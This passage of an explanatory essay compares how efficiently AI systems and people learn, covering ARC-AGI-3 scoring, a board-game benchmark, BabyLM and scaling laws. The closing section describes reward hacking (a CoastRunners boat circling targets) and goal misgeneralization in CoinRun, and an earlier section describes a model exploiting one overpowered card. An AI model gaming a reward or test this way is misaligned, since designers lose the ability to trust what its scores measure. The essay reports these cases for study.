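2. A second part takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the points gained.
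3. A third part estimates which actions look promising and how many points will follow.
4. Before each real move, the program tries out several sequences of actions inside this model and picks the action with the best predicted result.
5. Training then adjusts the weights so that the predicted states and points match what really happened, and so that the network's first guess at a good action moves towards the one the search preferred.

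The program also trains on each stored stretch of play many times. Two hours of real play therefore supports a great deal of imagined play, which requires computation but no more real play.

Despite its high average, the system failed badly at some games. A few very high scores pull up the mean, such as in Breakout, where a bat and ball knock out bricks and the system scored about 13 times as much as the tester. In Private Eye, a detective game in which most of the points come after long searches for clues, it scored about 100 points, compared with nearly 70,000 for the tester. A system can only plan towards a reward that its model predicts, and the model cannot learn to predict a reward that the system has never come across. The tester could guess, before earning any points, that a detective should look for clues.

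### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the ARC test, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of games that the player has never seen (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The games come with no instructions, so the player must work out both the controls and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

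The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't use much of the knowledge that helped the players in Dubey's study. The games still rely on more basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

There are 135 games, of which 25 are public and easier than the rest. To choose the 135, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, usually about ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from this selection rule, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. Individual attempts often failed, and only 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts at the public games listed in ARC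 Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* got through the last level. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it succeeds:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If a person needs ten actions to complete a level and the system needs 20, the system scores 25% for that level. The testers stop a run after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A system that completed every level of every game with twice as many actions as people would score 25% overall, so the score is not the share of games solved.

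### Which person to compare with

"Human actions" first meant the number of actions the second-best person took on each level. ARC Prize dropped this standard after finding a level where players had to make an early choice without the necessary information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a standard that others could not reliably reach by reasoning. The baseline is now the median person's number of actions. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level can make up for a slow one. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

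The median baseline covers only people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up or got stuck. By the last level of a hard game, it may be based on only two or three of the best players. A system therefore has to do better than a typical member of the public to match it. The baseline also does not account for thinking time. Neither people nor programs have a time limit on each move, but people had about 20 minutes per game, and a program can write thousands of words of reasoning before it presses a key.

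### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for those two later models. A model that completed only the first level of each five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%, so these models must have failed the first level of most games or taken far more actions than people.

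The next table shows later scores under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. In the other, its private reasoning carries over too. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the December figures from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

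| Reported in 2026 | Model | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models have worked out how a game functions, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

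### What the two set-ups measure

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) drew attention to the importance of the set-up. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not these games. The testing software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. As Noqta explains, the record available to the model still showed that it had moved a purple block, but not the hypothesis behind the move. When the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest part, which held the first discoveries about the game. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to condense the older part of the record instead of deleting it. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much per game.

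Astra's results support the same conclusion. In the standard set-up, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed before each move. With its reasoning preserved between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The 99.9% run, which preserved reasoning, cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same conclusions again.

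The preserved version seems to me fairer for comparing models with people. Someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago without deciding to write it down. The standard set-up also requires the model to predict what it will need to know later, when it has no memory of the game. That skill is useful and a good basis for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should have it. But a low score in that set-up can come from poor note-taking as well as from slow learning.

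Astra's notes were unusually compact. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. In a separate experiment that let Astra run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then a program for the fights, another for moving patrols and one that checked its predictions against the screen. Zeng and colleagues' software makes every model work this way. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside it. EfficientZero V2 takes the same approach, but with learned weights instead of readable code. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public games, using a rule that reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. People had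 no such tools, so scores obtained with code are less useful for comparing models with people.

### Had the models practised?

A jump from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months raises the suspicion that developers trained their models on similar games. The test games are hidden, so the models can't have memorised the solutions, but they could still have practised on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, even though the code was not in the prompt.

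As a precaution, the foundation gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The designers also checked for overlap by testing whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Overlap mattered in early tests, where software that researchers had tuned to three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

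Outsiders cannot check what Astra trained on, so its score could mean either that it learns new games quickly in general or that it has become very good at games of this particular kind. A smaller system gives some support to each explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Its weights did not change in response to the test games. But the system was heavily engineered for the competition, and one of the chosen entries used weights trained on recordings of the system at work.

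ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But the best models had failed the test almost completely in March, and after Astra's result it was no longer an example of something people learn faster than models do.

### Ten playthroughs of a board game

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes minutes, and the player sees each level once. Many skills need repeated practice, with a chance to reflect on mistakes between attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game played mostly with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five days of the game's story ten times and can achieve up to 21 objectives each time. It has the rulebook but has to discover the objectives.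 The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. The full record is far too long for the model to keep, so it can carry forward what it learns only in compacted summaries and its own notes.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the beginning. They started better than many beginners would, but their scores stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives.

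Much of the problem lay in a mechanic called fatigue. When a creature or obstacle tires the player, cards leave the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck loses one card per round anyway:

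rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 0.6 nearly doubles the time available. An expert deals with threats before pursuing objectives, but the models tended to rush at the objectives and were still making this mistake after 30 playthroughs.

The models also experimented too little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices alone give 32 types of deck. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through several practice games to reach the scored ones sooner.

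To test whether note-taking was the main obstacle, the researchers gave the models a guide written by an experienced player. The guide raised the models' scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, but even with good notes they did not play well. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

### One powerful card

Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, for $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. Two dropped out. The other 13 came from the researchers' networks and ranged from newcomers to people who already knew the game, so they are not a sample of beginners. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

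GPT-6 Astra then improved sharply on earlier models. According to Epoch AI's page on *Benjamin Ou*, one of the researchers, it got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one card that let a player avoid most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was, though the best human player had also discovered this.

In September, Epoch AI banned the card, removing it from the game and from all the reference material. The researchers accepted that using it was legitimate but wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". Whether the card was a shortcut depends on the intended solution. If the task is to score as many points as the rules allow, finding the card is exactly what a good learner should do, and both Astra and the best player solved it. If the task is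 to learn to manage fatigue and plan journeys, a strategy built on the card fails as soon as someone takes the card away. (Cases where a system earns a reward against its designers' wishes come up in a later section.)

The ban also makes the comparison with humans less exact, because the models now play without the card that the people had. This puts the models at a disadvantage against anyone who used it. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the best models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the top scorer.

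### When practice began to help

Epoch AI measures how much a model learns from practice by comparing its best score after the usual ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately. The comparison is needed because a model with a high score may have played well from the first game. A model that reaches nine objectives in the short version and 14 in the long one has gained five from practice.

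In July, these gains were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is slightly inconsistent with the result for Opus 5.5, which may not have carried over to other settings. In either case, the claim that models do not learn from practice in this game was out of date within a few months.

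The comparison with people's gains is rougher. People cannot forget the game and start again, so the researchers subtract each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. People knew that the early games would not count, which may have lowered their first scores and made their improvement look larger. If so, the gap between the models and people is smaller than measured. However, Epoch AI saw no sign that people had wasted those games.

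Technical settings affect scores about as much as practice does. When the software condensed the model's record sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. In July, an outside audit by Generality Labs found that models' notes contained unresolved contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes, and recommended making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure.

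### Actions, hours and computation

Whether networks learn games as efficiently as people depends on the measure of efficiency. Astra needs fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. EfficientZero V2 beats the human tester on more than half of the Atari games when both have had two hours of play.

People play these games at far lower cost than models, and with far less computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. It estimates that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. The price of a model's run covers more than electricity, so this figure is not directly comparable with Astra's $340, but the gap is very large.

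Prior experience is the hardest to equalise. EfficientZero V2 begins with none, which makes its two hours more impressive than the tester's. Astra begins with a vast amount of text, very likely including rulebooks, walkthroughs and the source code of games. People begin with a lifetime of handling objects, and Dubey's experiment shows that a simple game can take them ten times as long when they can't use what this taught them. So we can infer little from the efficiency of Astra or a person on a new game about how much experience it took to become that efficient.

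The learners also store what they learn in different places. EfficientZero V2 changes its weights, so it keeps its skill at a game after practice ends. Astra's weights stay the same while it plays. It learns in context, from its record and notes, and without them it would start the next session with nothing it had learned. Notes work well for facts, such as which button rotates a piece or which card is worth having. They seem to work less well for judgement, since the July models kept tiring themselves out even with an expert's advice at hand. A person who practises acquires both kinds of knowledge and can retain them without notes. However, a model's notes can be given unchanged to many copies of the model, whereas a person who has learned to manage fatigue in a board game still has to teach the next player.

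## Learning a language from a child's amount of speech

For language, it is possible to make a rough count of a learner's lifetime experience. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 197 million words

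Patel estimates that leading language models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times as much language as an 18-year-old has encountered, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times as much. Tokens are usually a little shorter than words, so the ratios are somewhat lower when measured in words.

Toddlers produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, according to the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Frank says that training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator".

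The ratios measure only how much language the learners received, without accounting for how much they learned from it. A leading model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which nobody learns to do from 200 million words. A fairer experiment trains a network on as much language as a person receives and tests what it can do.

### Training on 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge has run this experiment as an annual competition since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. They may repeat the text, but the total including repeats must stay below a billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes.

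The organisers supply a collection of text, though entrants can use their own. The supplied collection contains about 28 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 8 million from adult conversation.

Most of the tests compare probabilities. A model that knows English grammar should give "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of ten leading Strict-Small entries from 8 September 2026. The table gives the range of these scores on three of the nine tests.

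| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | Leading entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50% | 67.1–73.1% |
| Entity Tracking | Pick out what a box holds after things have moved | 20% | 16.6–29.4% |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday task | 37.5% | 36.1–40.7% |

Models trained on 10 million words learn a fair amount of grammar but hardly any physical common sense. Training on ten times as much text improves their knowledge of the world only a little. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the best score in the Strict track on a test of this knowledge, 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

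Small models come closest to large ones on grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on the BLiMP grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models trained on a child's amount of text learn many grammatical constructions, including difficult ones. But the BabyLM models fell short of both Llama and people on tests of language comprehension, and well short of children on a test of conversational norms, such as giving a relevant answer.

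Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, conclude that such models generally remain below human level on syntax, and they doubt how much the competition reveals about children. The models can see each sentence ten times, while a child hears it once. Many of them learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, but a listener has only the words already spoken. The winner of the 2024 round drew only about 10% of its training text from speech to children. The test is also lenient because it pairs each ungrammatical sentence with a correct version, whereas people can judge a sentence ungrammatical on its own.

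### Which methods helped

The most reliable improvements came from changing the architecture or what the model has to predict. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. A year later, a version of it averaged 43.5 across the Strict tests, ahead of the best new model at 39.0. Another successful method hides the words that the model predicts worst, so that less of the training is spent on easy ones.

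Methods that imitate childhood have been less successful. Entrants often ordered the text from simple to complex, with no consistent benefit. Choshen and colleagues report that no model taught by feedback from a larger one beat the best text-only models. They also report that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. This second result is weak evidence against learning from pictures, because the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have limited what models could learn.

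Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a shortcut in which the model guesses the next word from neighbouring words. This works in most text, so training does little to teach the model to use earlier text. For example, if a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, the model should use that sentence to work out where the key is now. The researchers hid more of the nearby clues and trained the model on selected words that it could recover from earlier text. This raised the average score from 42.02 to 42.25, the highest in Strict-Small at the time. An ordinary GPT-2 scored 37.38.

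The tests also suggest that some rules need a minimum amount of data. In one test, the model chooses the past tense of an invented verb, such as "veed", and the score measures how well its preferences match people's. Charpentier and colleagues saw no change in this score over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then a fairly steady rise. They suggest that the models may have been moving from memorised forms to a general rule, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

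### Recordings of real children

The BabyLM text comes from many sources, and no child has heard all of it. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University instead trained a network on recordings from one child, who wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of six months and two years. The 61 hours of footage they used cover about 1% of the child's waking life and contain roughly 250,000 spoken words.

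The network received frames from the video and transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training moved its internal codes for a frame and a sentence closer together if they came from the same moment, and further apart if they did not. People say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, so the word's code gradually came to match pictures of balls. Vong explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* that the network had no built-in information about how language works.

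When the researchers gave the network a word and four frames, it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored about 67%. The small network had an advantage because the test frames came from the same child's home. On photographs of objects from elsewhere, it got only about 35% right. The test also covered just 22 words, nearly all for things a camera can see, and the speech had already been divided into words for the network.

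In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) used audio recordings and gathered far more of them, recording family life in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days. The eight children whose data they have analysed so far heard between 6 and 27 million words, which agrees well with Frank's estimate.

The researchers trained a separate copy of a network on each child's recordings, in the order the child heard them. One part of the network learned to divide speech into short units of sound, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a sequence of sounds as learned when the network could reliably predict the whole sequence. At the end of each simulated day, they also replayed some speech from earlier days to the network, much as the brain seems to replay memories during sleep. Each copy learned thousands of words,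 at a pace close to the child's.

This shows that a general learning procedure can find words when given only as much speech as a child hears, but not that it learns what they mean. Parents reported which words their child understood or said, while the network only had to predict the sounds. The researchers also adjusted three settings to each child's pace, which makes the match less surprising, and replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech. Neither network learned to hold a conversation, so most of the gap between children and language models remains unexplained.

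### A head start from evolution

One explanation is that evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random weights and has to make up for that in training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what a language model learns. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, or about 750 megabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. Even at one byte per weight, a model with five trillion weights takes up five terabytes, over 6,000 times as much as the genome. He thinks evolution probably found a good learning procedure instead, and that each brain still has to learn its connections in one lifetime.

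The genome is too small to hold a large store of facts, but it could hold inherited preferences, which can be compact. In the cow and camel example, the animal rule took 1,000 bits to describe and gave the shorter total description only after about 3,100 photographs. A learner born with concepts that let it describe the same rule in 100 bits would prefer it almost from the start, and those concepts would take up very little of the genome.

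Linguists have long made a similar argument about grammar. In Noam Chomsky's version, as Bazin and colleagues summarise it, the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so something innate must narrow the choice. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who says that people "start out intelligent at simple things" and build on that, whereas AI can "start very dumb and become very smart". If this is right, people would still need less data than AI, and the reason would be that evolution gave them a better inductive bias.

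### Sight and touch

Children also see and handle the things that people talk about, so counting only words leaves out most of their data. Researchers have estimated from measurements on guinea pigs that each of the million fibres in a human optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. With an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 20 terabytes if each token carries four bits, so on this count the child has had about 15 times as much data as the model. Patel's estimate is much lower, equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The true figure depends on how much of what people see is repetition.

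His main reply, which does not depend on the total, is that people born blind or deaf become just as intelligent as anyone else, and a deaf person who signs and reads may take in far fewer than 200 million words. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data that reach the brain, so if the quantity of data were the explanation, losing sight should do enormous damage.

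This is a strong argument against quantity, but it does not show that words are enough. Deafblind people still touch things, move about and interact with others who respond to them. In *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the psychologist Caroline Rowland emphasises that children seek out experiences, for instance by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting. A child who points at a dog and hears "dog" has chosen a useful example, whereas a language model in pretraining, its first training stage, gets whatever text comes next in the collection.

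### What a larger brain can explain

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel puts leading models at about five trillion weights, so if one synapse does the work of one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models do learn more from the same text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much in 2022, by training over 400 language models and fitting a formula to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

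L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is that from having too little data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants 1% more weights must accept about 1% less data. At the best split, the gain from the extra weights exactly cancels the loss from the missing data, which means that

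a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The weights term is therefore 0.82 times the data term (0.28/0.34). How much less data would such a model need if it had unlimited weights?

1. Count the data term as 1. The weights term is then 0.82, and the two add up to 1.82.
2. Unlimited weights reduce the weights term to zero.
3. The loss stays the same if the data term rises from 1 to 1.82.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

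In general, giving a model unlimited weights would reduce the data it needs by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b), where a and b are the scaling exponents for model size and data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024, and their exponents give a factor of about 7. A model with 20 times as many weights could use about 4.5 times less data. If people need 50,000 times less, model size alone leaves a factor of thousands unexplained. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

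That conclusion applies the formula far outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it on, which was models with up to 16 billion weights, trained on at least five billion tokens. Nobody has checked that it holds for a network with trillions of weights and only 200 million words, and the separation into two independent terms may fail there. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that very large networks, trained with large steps and strong restraints on their weights, might suddenly begin to generalise as people do, but this remains a proposal.

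The calculation also holds the loss fixed, and loss is an odd measure for people. Commenters on Patel's essay pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next word, and that a small improvement in loss may produce a large improvement in some ability. So the formula gives the amount of data a model needs to predict text equally well, not the amount it needs to reason or converse equally well.

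### Getting more from the same text

Some researchers argue that most of the gap would disappear in a fair comparison. They attribute it to evolution, sensory experience, brain size and a choice by developers. Because internet text has been cheap, developers have had little reason to make models learn as much as possible from each page.

There is evidence that networks could learn more from the same amount of text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write a new document related to a given one, then added its output to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a network on grids of cells that change according to hidden rules before training it on any text. It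 then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. About 160 million tokens of these grids were more helpful than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, perhaps because the network could predict the grids only by inferring the rules behind them.

These savings are useful, but even if they combined perfectly they would not reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands. Most of them also save data by using more computation. Byrnes objects to counting them at all when comparing networks with people. A person replaying a memory is not attending to anything new, so replay takes time away from fresh experience, while a network can reread its data as often as the available computation allows.

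### Learning from a few examples

A stronger reply is that a trained model learns fast. A leading model can often continue in an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, and it can use a new programming library after reading the documentation once. This is in-context learning, which GPT-6 Astra also used on unfamiliar games. It even works for languages. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its input for Kalamang, a language that is spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia and hardly appears on the internet. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

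On this view, a child's first language should be treated as the product of evolution as well as infancy, and a trained model should be compared with an adult learning something new.

However, models need a great deal of data before they can learn quickly. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test in-context learning but found that it does not emerge reliably in models trained on so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 12 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Patel adds that even after pretraining, developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without that many teachers.

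Examples may also be of limited help. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of text covering only what American children learn up to the fifth grade. Examples in the input, further training and larger models all improved performance on elementary-school material, but none helped much with more advanced mathematics. The largest model had five billion weights, and the researchers did not give ten-year-olds the same few examples, so the result may reflect the difficulty of the mathematics as much as the models' ability to learn.

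Byrnes proposes a test that gives a general-purpose network a lifetime of experience before it learns to drive. The network would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours in a car, which is about how long a teenager takes to learn. If any known method could produce a good driver this way, he argues, the companies that have spent years collecting data on the road would have used it. His opponents answer that a network of the necessary size would not fit in a car's computer, though they accept that a few ideas are still missing. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be a very large network of the present kind, but he rejects the idea because brains keep learning all the time and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

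Both sides agree that people learn from less data than neural networks do, and that current methods lack something. They disagree about whether the missing part is a new kind of algorithm or a combination of known algorithms with much more computation.

### Slow learning and shallow learning

A learner that needs more data does not necessarily end up with a shallower grasp of the subject, because depth depends on how well the learned rule holds up when conditions change. The small networks that learned modular addition needed thousands of passes through their training sums, when a person could have learned the method from one explanation with a clock, but they still ended up with a method that generalises. The French pupils who calculated the captain's age had needed far fewer exercises to learn a rule that fails whenever a problem makes no sense.

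Language models usually learn less shallow solutions when they are trained on more data. The BabyLM models, trained on only about as many words as a child hears, rely on neighbouring words and lose track of what a text says is in a box.

Large amounts of training data make it harder to measure how deeply a model generalises. Patel compares a leading model to Frankenstein's monster, sewn together from a billion carefully made examples. Such a model could do well on almost any ordinary test without having learned general rules, because its training would have covered something close to each question. To test for general rules, researchers need problems unlike anything in the training data, and it is difficult to be sure a problem is new when the data contains trillions of tokens.

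Slow learning is also a problem in itself when data are scarce. A child in a Kalamang-speaking family can learn the language from the people in the village. Gemini could translate Kalamang from a book because it had already learned other languages from an enormous amount of text. The few hundred pages in its input would have been useless to a network that started from random weights.

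## Reward signals and the loopholes in them

In reinforcement learning, designers have to express what they want as a number, the reward. Many goals are hard to express that way, so designers often reward something easier to measure that usually accompanies the goal. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted to encourage. People could disagree about whether this happened with the powerful card in Earthborne Rangers, but other cases are clearer.

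### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a system that chooses actions) that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

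The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

An example with invented figures shows why circling scores more than racing. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 40 targets worth 100 points each, for a total of 4,000. A boat that circles three targets every six seconds earns 50 points a second, so it reaches 4,000 in 80 seconds and can keep scoring for as long as the game runs.

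Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way because a learner that earns something only at the finish may never get there. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they have a particular form:

reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here Φ could be the number of metres of the course that the boat has covered. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the total for a whole trip is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. A boat that circles loses on one half of the loop what it gains on the other, so circling earns nothing. This would have fixed the boat race, but it requires a formula for progress, and nobody has one for a task such as writing good software.

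### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also go wrong even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a figure starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agents could not memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

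The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Such an agent often picks up the coin by accident, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference might come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its success rate was therefore not evidence that it was looking for the coin.

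The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than following the rule "run right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A second part of the system estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, running right in the first and the wall in the second.

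More varied training helps. Agents sought the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Varying the goal's position worked less well in a maze game, where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within one corner, the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

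### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

The boat and the figure in CoinRun both end up doing something their designers didn't want, but for different reasons.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What earned the reward | Hitting targets, as a substitute for racing | Getting the coin, which was the real goal |
| What the agent learned | Circle three targets | Run to the right |
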